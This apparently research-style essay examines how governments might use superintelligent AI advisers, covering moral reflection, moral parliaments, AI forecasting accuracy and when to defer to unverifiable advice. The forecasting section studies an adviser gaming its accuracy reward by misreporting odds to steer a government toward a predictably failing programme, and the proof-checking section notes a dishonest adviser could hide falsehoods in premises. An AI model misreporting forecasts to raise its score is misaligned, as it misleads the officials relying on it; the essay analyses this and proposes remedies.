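Bostrom would rather set aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way, for humans and other animals, and let the other hundred billion galaxies become hedonium. He thinks this is consistent with placing great weight on morality. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, disagrees. The choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to judging it. Bostrom might be choosing 10^24 thriving beings over 10^45 even happier ones, which on this theory would dwarf every wrong that anyone has ever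 committed. Pointing to the other galaxies is like excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. (Häggström admits that he would want the preserve too.)

Häggström would be right if people were certain of hedonistic utilitarianism. But someone who thinks it is only probably true can reasonably keep the preserve, because they might be wrong about ethics. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post makes roughly this reply.

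Perhaps nobody needs to choose between asking what is right and asking what people would want. As KatjaGrace points out, if people care about objective morality, a system that extrapolates their wishes will investigate it for them. Yudkowsky says that if some moral argument would convince any open-minded person, his method would find it. But the method wouldn't find a moral truth that people wouldn't care about however long they thought about it.

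### The order of the arguments

The main concern in these proposals is that different people might reach different conclusions. The same person might also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they hear the arguments.

Take population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. The total view adds up everyone's welfare. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount *c* from each life before adding, so an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*. For welfare levels *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on:

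- total view: value = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + …
- critical-level view: value = (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + …

Suppose Mira starts with no opinion. She first hears about a couple who could have a happy child without making anyone worse off. Having the child seems to make the world better, so Mira concludes that every life worth living adds value, and accepts the total view. She then hears about the "repugnant conclusion". Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion, while 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, have a total of 2 trillion, so the total view implies that the second world is better. This surprises Mira, but she reflects that nobody has reliable intuitions about trillions of people, and she keeps her view.

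Now suppose she hears about the two worlds first. The first seems obviously better to her, so she looks for a theory that ranks it higher and settles on one with a critical level of 5. The first world then scores 950 billion and the second −8 trillion. When she hears about the couple, she agrees that their child would make the world better, since the child's welfare would be well above 5, but she rejects the general claim that every life worth living adds value.

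The critical-level view has its own ugly consequence, which is that adding people who suffer can be better than adding people who are mildly happy. Adding 10 lives with a welfare of −10 scores −150, while adding 100 lives with a welfare of 3 scores −200. If Mira already accepts the total view when she learns this, she takes it as confirmation of that view. If she already holds the critical-level view, she may decide that this consequence is easier to accept than the repugnant conclusion.

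In both cases Mira has heard every argument, and we can suppose that she knows as much and thinks as fast as we like. Nobody knows whether real people, after very long reflection, would reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they heard the arguments, but order does affect some reasoners, including the language models that Wasson and colleagues tested.

A lot could depend on the result. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that the ideal critical-level world might contain around 1% of the value it could have by the total view's standards, and that the ideal total-view world might be worse than nothing by critical-level standards.

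It is unclear which order of arguments counts as ideal. An adviser could simulate Mira's reflection with the arguments in thousands of random orders and report that she accepts the total view in, say, 60% of them. Someone would still have to decide which arguments to include, and whether five versions of the argument about the couple count as one or five. The adviser could instead ask Mira which order she would want, which is close to Yudkowsky's rule that volitions should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But she probably has no opinion about this today, and if she reflected more before answering, the order in which she heard the arguments might influence her answer.

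Yudkowsky expected that different starting methods might settle into different stable end points, each best by its own standards. This didn't worry him much, provided that people end up somewhere good, and he compared the programmers' influence to that of a bird chirping outside their window. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because programmers, unlike the bird, could knowingly pick an end point they like. A reply to *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* is also optimistic, arguing that there are many good ways to leave the choice of values to a careful, indirect process. Having many ways helps if they all lead to roughly the same values, or if people don't much mind which values they end up with.

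If nobody openly chooses the order of the arguments, it will be decided by whoever trains the adviser and, to a lesser extent, whoever words the question. A government could instead require the adviser to report its answers under several orders. If the answer stays the same, order doesn't matter for that question. If it changes, officials at least learn that "what we would conclude on reflection" has no single answer, in which case Yudkowsky recommends keeping the options open. The problem would remain if people did the reflecting themselves over a long period, since they would also hear the arguments in some order.

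### A parliament of moral views

When people have to act before they agree, they can use a moral parliament, which gives each moral view seats in proportion to its support. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), a view's support is how likely one person thinks it is to be true. If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog would instead give seats according to how many people would hold each view after ideal reflection. In his illustration, 50% of people end up as totalists, 30% hold a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and 20% hold a critical-level view.

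Suppose this parliament has 100 seats and must decide what to do with nearby resources (those in our own galaxy) and distant ones. The table gives invented scores for how each group rates the possible plans by its own standards, from 0 for a plan it regards as worthless to 100 for the plan it likes best.

| Plan | Totalists (50 seats) | Person-affecting (30) | Critical-level (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
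| As many lives as possible everywhere, most of them barely worth living | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Nearby resources for people alive today, distant ones unused | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fewer but excellent lives everywhere | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| A lottery between these three plans, weighted by seats | 58 | 30 | −30 |
| A bargain: nearby resources for people alive today, distant ones for many very good lives | 75 | 100 | 60 |

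Under majority voting, the totalists can block any plan the others propose but can't pass their own without support. With one more seat, they could impose their favourite plan and would have no reason to offer the other members anything. The critical-level members would then get a universe they regard as much worse than an empty one.

Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 50% of the votes has a 50% chance of winning. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the parliamentary model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion, explains that this keeps a majority bloc from having absolute power. It also gives every group a reason to bargain, because all three prefer the deal in the last row to the lottery they would otherwise face. The lottery averages 58 for the totalists (0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 40).

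The bargain works because the person-affecting members want the nearby resources and don't mind what happens in galaxies that nobody alive today will use, while the totalists care mostly about the distant galaxies, where nearly all the room is. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a similar deal, in which present-day values govern nearby space and distant space goes to whatever is most valuable. This arrangement resembles Bostrom's preserve, except that moral disagreement justifies it.

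Some other possible deals are worse for the minority. The totalists could offer the person-affecting members the nearby resources and fill the distant galaxies with lives barely worth living. The two groups have 80 seats between them. If that plan scores 99 for the totalists, they would average about 87, which beats the 75 they get from the three-way bargain. The critical-level members would average −60. The person-affecting members would lose out too, though, because they would get what they want only 80% of the time. They therefore hold the balance of power over distant galaxies they don't care about. Dividing up space doesn't help the critical-level members, because they object to lives barely worth living wherever those lives are.

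The parliament has some problems of its own:

- A parliament that can change its own rules might vote to expel a minority, as in Yudkowsky's case of the 80% and the 20%. People who discussed the model at two workshops in Boston looked at an AI that runs on such a parliament and builds its successor, and couldn't find a way to keep the arrangement stable. Protecting every group's seats is the obvious reply, but somebody then has to define which decisions count as removing a seat.
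- The result can depend on when the groups bargain. Before anyone knows how big the universe is, totalists would gladly give up their influence in a small universe for more influence in a vast one. If the universe then turns out to be "small", with a mere hundred billion galaxies in reach, they have traded away their say over all of them. Wei Dai, who raised this puzzle, calls it a central open problem for the model in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*.
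- The seats depend on how people reflect. If enough people hear about the repugnant conclusion first, the totalists could have 20 seats and the critical-level members 50. Bargaining softens this, since a group that loses seats usually still gets something.

Advisers can already use the method on smaller questions. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues built a Moral Parliament Tool and applied it to three cases of sharing out healthcare resources, where people understand the options they are comparing.

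### Could people even ask the right question?

The computer scientist Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it did exactly what people told it. It would have options that no human has thought of and that human concepts describe poorly. No human can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short "memoirs" by these humans.

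In one scenario, the humans do only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never develop science, so they don't know what to do when a disease wipes out colonies. In another, the ants have rewarded the humans for killing anteaters, so the humans breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. In a third, the humans may study freely but can help only by telling the ants things, which is roughly an adviser's position. They can tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the colonies die of a fungus that the humans have identified.

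Conitzer's last memoir is about idealised reflection. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, amid some controversy, that they would want to travel close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is a fact for the Council to find. An ant that understood relativity would be so different from ordinary ants that we might learn nothing about them from its wishes. If the Council instead maximised ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

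There are several possible replies, and Conitzer discusses most of them:

- The gap might be smaller. If a superintelligence is only somewhat beyond the best human experts, people could follow it with effort and help. Conitzer isn't convinced, and points out that after a century physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics.
- People could settle for less. In one memoir, the humans treat the anthill as sacred and protect it from every threat, including volcanoes and meteorites. The ants miss out on the rest of the universe, but plenty of people might accept a deal like that.
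- If moral realism is true, the system could find out what is right without human concepts to guide it. Conitzer thinks this would make it easier to leave things to a superintelligence, but people might not like the answer, which could be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards.
- People could get help from AI that is advanced but not yet superhuman, or take a long time to reflect first. Conitzer thinks aligning a superintelligence really well might require solving every problem in philosophy, but computer scientists often find decent approximate solutions to problems that they can't solve exactly.

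Yudkowsky's notion of distance offers another reply. He imagines Fred, who comes from an isolated people who have never heard of AI, and who has no idea how to design one. Fred still has wishes that apply to AI, since he wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips. His ignorance matters much more when an AI would do something for him that he can't understand, and Yudkowsky would require far more agreement before it acts in such cases.

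Unlike ants, people can also understand a consequence without understanding its cause. An adviser could tell a government that a disease will kill half the population unless it acts, and ministers who know no biology would understand the danger. The ant analogy is most worrying for options whose consequences people couldn't understand either. Conitzer's argument gives some reason to expect such options exist, but if he is right, nobody can say what they are.

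## How would superintelligent advice on long-term policy work?

Most policies that governments consider are much easier to describe than the options Conitzer has in mind. Suppose a government asks a superintelligent adviser how to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the country within the next hundred years. The consultation might go like this:

1. The government states its aim. "Lower the risk" isn't enough, because the adviser needs to know what the government would give up for a lower risk and whose losses it counts.
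2. The adviser generates options, probably far more than a ministry could, and discards any that are worse than another option in every respect.
3. It forecasts what would follow from each remaining option. It puts the risk at 10% if the government does nothing. Policy A would cut this to 6% and cost 2% of the country's output every year. Policy B would cut it to 9% and cost nothing.
4. It works out which facts or values would change the answer.
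5. The government chooses, and the adviser revises its forecasts as events unfold so that the government can change course.

A probability on its own is of little use to someone making a decision, though researchers mostly measure how good the forecasts are. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less so, and that they need to compare many alternatives. Human forecasters are usually too slow and expensive for this, and AI is already much cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a system built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody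 will know how good these estimates were until 2040. FutureSearch's system also explained its reasoning and offered to rank the technical approaches to preventing colds.

### Same forecasts, different choices

Whether A or B is better depends on how much weight the government gives to future people. We can measure losses in years of national output, assuming that output stays constant. If the catastrophe is equally likely to come at any point in the century, it destroys an average of 50 years of this century's output. Policy A costs 2% of output for 100 years, or 2 years of output in total. It lowers the risk by three percentage points more than B does, which is worth 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 years to people living this century. That is less than the 2 years A costs, so B is better if only those people count.

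Now suppose the country would otherwise last another 1,000 years after that. Let *w* be the weight the government gives to people in those later centuries, where 1 means they count as much as people in this century. A's extra benefit becomes 1.5 + 0.03 × 1,000 × *w*, or 1.5 + 30*w*.

| Weight on later people (*w*) | A's extra benefit, in years of output | A's cost | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
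| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | B |
| 1/100 | 1.8 | 2 | B |
| 1/10 | 4.5 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 31.5 | 2 | A |

The choice flips at *w* = 1/60. As with the discount rate, more accurate forecasts wouldn't settle a disagreement between two governments about *w*. The calculation is crude, since most people value their lives at more than the income they earn, and counting that extra value would favour A. But a fuller calculation would still leave some range of costs in which the choice depended on *w*.

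But advice about means can sometimes make a disagreement about ends irrelevant. If A cost less than 1.5% of output, it would be the better choice even for a government that gave later people no weight. An adviser that reported this threshold and then looked for a cheaper version of A might do more good than one that refined the 6% figure to 6.2%.

### Forecasts about policies nobody has adopted

The 6% and the 9% are conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if the government adopted a particular policy. Ordinary forecasts can change what they predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of inflation forecasts, which affect inflation by changing how consumers behave. Similarly, an adviser that announces a 10% risk of catastrophe might frighten the government into reducing that risk. Asking "what if we adopt A?" avoids this problem by making the government's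 response part of the question.

However, conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones. If the government adopts policy A, nobody will find out what policy B would have done. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes a model of how epidemics develop under different policies. The researchers could test the model only against the policies that officials had adopted, and had to trust it for the others.

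It is also easy to confuse what a policy would cause with what we should expect if we see someone adopt it. Dynomight explains the difference in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a post about prediction markets in which traders bet on, say, Tesla's share price if the company fires Elon Musk, and get their money back if it doesn't. A low price might mean that firing Musk would hurt Tesla, or just that the board would fire him only if Tesla were already in trouble. Similarly, governments may pay for expensive safety programmes only when they have reason to be frightened, so a country that adopts policy A could be in more danger than one that doesn't, even if A works.

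Letting the market make the decision doesn't fix this. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. Traders should pay more for B, although A is more likely to land heads, because if somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and everyone who bet on it will get their money back. When Bolton Bailey ran this as an experiment, traders bid B far above A.

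The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replies that the distortion arises only if information comes out after traders set the price but before the decision. He would announce decisions just before making them and let insiders trade. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. A government could similarly give an AI adviser everything officials know on the day they decide. Alexander suggests asking the AI for the causal forecast, which FutureSearch added as a feature after seeing a draft of his article. But he acknowledges that there may be no way to grade the answer afterwards.

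An adviser that developers reward for accuracy also has a reason to mislead. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two programmes looks more likely to succeed. Programme 1 has a 50% chance of success and programme 2 has a 25% chance. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so 0 is perfect and more negative scores are worse.

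- If the adviser is honest, the government adopts programme 1, and the adviser's expected score is ln(0.5) = −0.69.
- If it claims that programme 1 has only a 20% chance, the government adopts programme 2. The adviser told the truth about that one, so its expected score is 0.25 × ln(0.25) + 0.75 × ln(0.75) = −0.56.

The adviser scores better by steering the government towards the programme that will probably fail, because the failure is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that if there is one adviser and the government always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

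The government could sometimes choose a policy at random, so that any forecast might be tested, but it would then have to adopt some policies that it expected to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that if the government randomises only rarely, the adviser's rewards become very erratic. The paper proposes scoring forecasters on observable proxies for each policy's consequences instead. Hudson's solution is to use several advisers and score each on how much it beats the rest. An adviser that steers the government towards a more predictable policy then gains nothing, because its rivals' scores rise by the same amount. The main proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities, and Hudson has tested the idea only in a toy environment.

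Choosing at random is practical on a small scale. In a randomised trial, some people get the treatment and others don't, so researchers can see both outcomes. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how much an outcome varies), compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. The models' stated uncertainty was also about right.

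*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) found less encouraging results when it tested language models on two field experiments, in Ghana and Sweden, that had raised COVID-19 vaccination. The models failed to reproduce how the programmes had changed people's behaviour, even after the researchers fine-tuned them on related trials and a pilot of the same trial. Two trials are a much smaller sample than Vivalt's, but they suggest that good average accuracy can hide failures on the policy a government cares about. Predictions about a century of national policy cannot be checked this way, because nobody can run a randomised trial of it.

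### AI against the best human forecasters

AI became roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters in 2026 on questions that resolve within months. Human superforecasters still led on results up to October 2025, by 0.017 points on a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that this lead was equal to about a year of AI progress. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for the best of these systems, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, so the data gave no real reason to think that either side was better.

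The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, on different questions, so it had to adjust for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters usually do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it isn't neutral, but the objection seems fair.

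Another worry is that AI systems copy the prediction-market prices they can see. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than they would have by submitting the market price unchanged. A Cassi entry and the superforecasters' median beat the price, but neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids relying on old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions about the future. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The best individual humans still have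 an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

It is unclear how much better than people a superintelligence could be at forecasting. Alexander quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. He expects the next year or two to show whether they are right. Vivalt's data show a possible plateau. On trials published since May, the mean squared error was 0.0299 for GPT-5.1 and 0.0226 for Opus 4.6, but the later and generally stronger Fable 5 scored 0.0235 and GPT-6 Astra 0.0213. Subtracting the noise in the trials doesn't change the pattern much. However, the sample is small, and none of these models is a superintelligence.

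### A century without feedback

Some things may be impossible to forecast at any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, a superintelligence that measured the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely than we do could forecast only about 20 days further ahead. But this limits some forecasts much more than others. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day in 2090, but we can safely predict that July will be warmer there than January. An adviser might similarly estimate the risk of a war this century without being able to say what would start it.

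A harder problem for long-term advice is that the results come too late for anyone to correct their mistakes. Suppose the government adopts policy A and the century passes safely. The chance of that outcome was 94% if the adviser was right that A would reduce the risk to 6%, and 90% if A had no effect. After a hundred years, the government would therefore have almost no evidence about whether the policy had worked.

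People have the same difficulty with human forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, so the scores don't help anyone decide which group to believe about the rest of the century. Even very large datasets cover only short horizons. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, none of which asked about events more than several years away. The forecasts were generally well calibrated but showed systematic bias in some very important areas.

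An adviser can partly get around this by breaking a long forecast into steps that people can check sooner. If policy A depends on a treaty, the adviser could forecast whether rival countries will sign it within three years and how many inspections they will allow in the fourth. If these forecasts proved wrong, the government would have reason to change course long before 2126. But it would still rely on the adviser's account of how the treaty affects the risk.

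Officials may also ignore the forecasts that matter most. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports efforts to get such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He may be right, but he admits that someone who didn't want to believe the estimates would say the same thing.

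### Building the tools early

Governments needn't wait for a superintelligence to get some of these benefits. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people worried about catastrophic risks should speed up particular AI applications, such as:

- forecasting, fact-checking and philosophical tools that help people see problems coming;
- tools that negotiate agreements or verify that countries are keeping to a treaty;
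- tools that reduce a specific risk, for example by automating research on AI safety or screening for dangerous pathogens.

When AI is improving quickly, bringing a useful tool forward by a few months could mean that it arrives before the danger it addresses. People can also build such tools without anyone's agreement, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology usually requires a consensus. Forethought suggests collecting datasets of known mistakes in decision-making, building benchmarks for negotiation tools, and persuading whoever controls large amounts of computing power to use some of it for these applications. It thinks perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this work.

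Forethought concedes that commercial demand will already drive the development of the most profitable tools, so extra effort would speed them up little. Forecasting tools may now be in this group, since startups are making money from them. Tools for verifying treaties have fewer customers, so extra effort there would probably make more difference, but they could also do more harm. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could lead to extortion or lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them.

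The best-known system for helping groups agree is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. People write down their views on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, a second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system picks the statement with the broadest support. Participants then criticise the statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

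A tool like this could help citizens decide how much weight to give later generations, which the forecasts about A and B leave open. But it finds common ground among the people who take part, and people born in 2150 can't take part. If the participants all care little about later centuries, they might easily agree on policy B.

### Problems that intelligence may not solve

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that it is hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence couldn't solve or at least help to solve, and gave disease, poverty and environmental destruction as examples. He was imagining a system equipped with advanced nanotechnology. Such a system could do much more than an adviser that only answers questions.

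*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter for a book on AI ethics, doubts that superintelligence would solve problems such as climate change. Climate change is hard to solve largely because many people and organisations that act in their own short-term interests would have to behave differently. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and be cheap and quick enough to carry out. The chapter argues that there may be no such solution, and that even a superintelligence might not find one in time. It therefore opposes using so much energy to build AI faster in the hope that the AI will fix the climate.

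Parts of this argument are outdated. The chapter claims that superintelligence is probably not close, mainly because of the weaknesses of AI systems from 2024 and earlier. It also argues that a maximally intelligent system would need vast amounts of time to calculate, but a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only has to be much more intelligent than people.

The point about coordination applies however capable AI becomes. Alexander, who is far more optimistic about AI, observes that governments already keep many policies that no honest expert supports, and wonders why one more expert would change that.

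How much coordination a problem requires depends partly on the available technology. If an adviser worked out how to make clean energy much cheaper than coal, most countries would switch out of self-interest. It might also design a treaty that countries could verify without revealing military secrets, which would help governments that want an agreement but don't trust each other. It could do much less where every workable solution would hurt people with the power to block it. Somebody would then have to compensate, persuade or overrule them, and an adviser can at most recommend which.

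## When is it reasonable to believe advice one cannot check?

A government has to decide whether to believe a superintelligent adviser's recommendation before acting on it. This is easy for some kinds of answer. If a notorious liar says that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two factors and see that he is right, even though finding them takes some work.

Computer-checked proofs do the same for much harder mathematics. The author writes the proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from axioms or earlier results by one of a few fixed rules. A program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The check is the same whether the author is a genius, a fraud or a misaligned superintelligence. When Anthropic's models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people did not have to rely on the models' honesty to accept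 the result.

Mathematicians still have to trust that the checker works and that the formal statement means what they think it means. A system could define "prime" slightly differently from how mathematicians do, and so prove a different theorem from the one they wanted. But people can usually read the statement and its definitions, even if the proof is far too long for them to read.

Suppose the adviser says that the government should adopt policy A. If it wrote out its argument formally, a computer could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. But the premises would include claims about how rival countries will behave for a hundred years and how much weight future generations deserve, which no proof checker can test. A dishonest adviser would put the falsehood there. People would have to decide how far to trust the adviser about those premises.

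### Three accounts of deference

The boldest view is preemption, on which an expert's word replaces a person's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Raz's main argument, quoted in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), is about track records. Suppose an official is right 70% of the time on some kind of question and her adviser is right 95% of the time. She could form her own view first and then give the adviser's answer some extra weight. Her error rate would then match the adviser's in the cases where she agreed with it, but would stay as high as before in the cases where she overruled it, so she would do best never to overrule it.

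Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which people and rats predict which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes at random 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey replies that the official could always follow the adviser without setting her own reasons aside, by giving its word enough weight to outweigh them. Some policies would also do better than always following it, such as following it except when she knows it is wrong. And if she ignores all other evidence for years and the adviser turns out to be a fraud, she has nothing else to rely on. Lackey would treat every expert like an expert witness at a trial, whose testimony the jurors weigh along with the other evidence.

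Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption with an argument that I think readers should find harder to dismiss.

If an expert has already considered everything a layperson knows and has weighed it better, a layperson who adds her own reasons counts them twice and moves away from the better judgement. This argument holds only if she has no relevant evidence that the expert lacks, the judgement falls within the expert's field, and the evidence supports only one reasonable answer. Even then, she has to set aside only her reasons from the expert's field. If a weather forecaster predicts a rain of potatoes, she can still object on the basis of physics, though not on the basis of her own ideas about the weather.

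Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks preemption is especially risky with AI. People often can't follow an AI system's reasoning, it shows no hesitation or self-doubt, and its good record may lead them to assume that it has already considered what they know. On his "total evidence" account, its output is one reason among others. Users should withhold or revisit deference if:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
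- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- they have evidence of their own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise they should defer. In practice, this view is closer to preemption with four exceptions than its name suggests. But the exceptions cover many cases, and Lange thinks few current systems qualify for deference, though some medical-imaging systems come close.

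The principle of epistemic heed, a compromise designed for superintelligence, is that people should use their own reason as much as possible while paying close attention to what the superintelligence concludes. They work out an answer themselves, compare it with the machine's, try to understand any difference, and lean towards the machine's answer where its superiority is evident. The aim is to benefit from better answers without losing the practical wisdom that people develop by making decisions. But the principle assumes a "perfect" superintelligence that poses no existential risk, so it gives little help in recognising a good adviser.

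### When the conclusion seems monstrous

Suppose the adviser tells the government to let an epidemic kill a million citizens whom the government could save. The adviser claims that this would greatly reduce the risk of everyone in the country dying later in the century. Its explanation runs to thousands of pages, and nobody can follow it.

Zagzebski discusses a milder case, in which a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because the patient is surer that the prescription is wrong than that the doctor is reliable. Lackey objects that the patient is then just weighing evidence. If the doctor's word had really replaced the patient's other reasons, he would have no reasons left for judging the prescription absurd.

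Grundmann also rejects Zagzebski's answer, but he keeps preemption. He says the patient needs reasons from outside the doctor's field, such as that he would have heard if doctors ever prescribed so many pills. Grundmann accepts that taking the pills might be rational in an isolated community where nobody has such information. He says much the same about believing a trusted pastor who teaches that women are morally inferior to men, if the congregation has no contact with moral experts who disagree.

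He accepts these consequences partly because true claims can also seem absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the contestant's chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but about 85% of people don't switch. Moral truths could be just as surprising. For example, advice to free every slave would presumably have surprised many ancient Greeks.

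However, a superintelligence would remove most of the safeguards that Grundmann relies on. It would be better than people at physics and logic as well as ethics, so they could hardly use knowledge from outside its field to object. He also allows laypeople to appeal to their numbers. If 1,000 people who are each right slightly more than half the time independently get the same answer to a sum, their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90% of the time. Nearly everybody would reject the advice about the epidemic, but their moral intuitions aren't independent, because they share an evolutionary history and often a culture. So preemption seems to imply that the government should believe the adviser, provided the government still has good reason to regard it as an authority.

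Lange's account gives the opposite answer, because nobody has validated the adviser on questions like this one. But the same exception covers welcome moral advice and any forecast about the next century. A government that followed Lange's rule could use such advice as evidence, but it couldn't defer to the adviser on the questions where it most wanted help. Officials who followed the principle of epistemic heed would study the explanation and fail to understand it, so they would still have to weigh their own judgement against the adviser's superior intelligence.

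A lot depends on whether a monstrous conclusion can itself be evidence against the adviser. Grundmann says it can't, and that people need some independent sign of error or lying to doubt the adviser. He compares the situation to being told that a red lamp is shining on some objects. The objects' colour gives no reason to think the informant lied, however red they look.

The comparison is weaker than it seems. The objects would look red under a red lamp, so their appearance is what we would expect if the informant were honest. But we would expect monstrous advice much more often from an adviser with bad goals than from an honest one. Grundmann allows in a footnote that people may reject outrageous judgements when they have only weak evidence of expertise. If nobody can inspect a system's goals, the evidence that it is a trustworthy authority may well be weak.

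### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Many philosophers find moral deference odd even when the adviser is reliable. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* compares two cases. Luc believes a geography expert who tells him that Tartu is in Estonia, which seems unobjectionable. John believes a moral expert who tells him that eating meat is permissible, relying only on her word, and this seems suspicious. Sarah McGrath, who raised this puzzle, presents it as a problem for moral realists, because if there are moral facts, it is unclear why people shouldn't ask an expert about them.

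Hills (2013) answers in *Moral Testimony* that John may gain moral knowledge but not moral understanding. To understand why eating meat is permissible, he would have to be able to follow an explanation, give one in his own words, and reason from the explanation to the conclusion. He would also have to do the same in similar cases that nobody had discussed with him. People mostly acquire these abilities through practice.

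Hills argues that understanding matters because it helps people judge new cases correctly and lets them act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told her to does the right thing, but she isn't responding to what makes it right. Hills accepts, however, that people with poor moral judgement may do better to follow advice. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* similarly concedes that deferring might almost always be the right choice and still be worse than knowing for oneself.

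*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that the standard examples are odd for other reasons. In one of them, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. It is disturbing that Sam has to ask, but since he doesn't know the answer, phoning is a good idea. Ordinary cases seem fine, such as a couple asking a friend whether it is fair to expect the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. The friend has nothing to gain and may be better at noticing unfairness, whereas the couple might talk themselves into the convenient answer if they kept thinking. Sliwa adds that seeking reliable advice out of a desire to do right is praiseworthy, and that advice can help people gain understanding.

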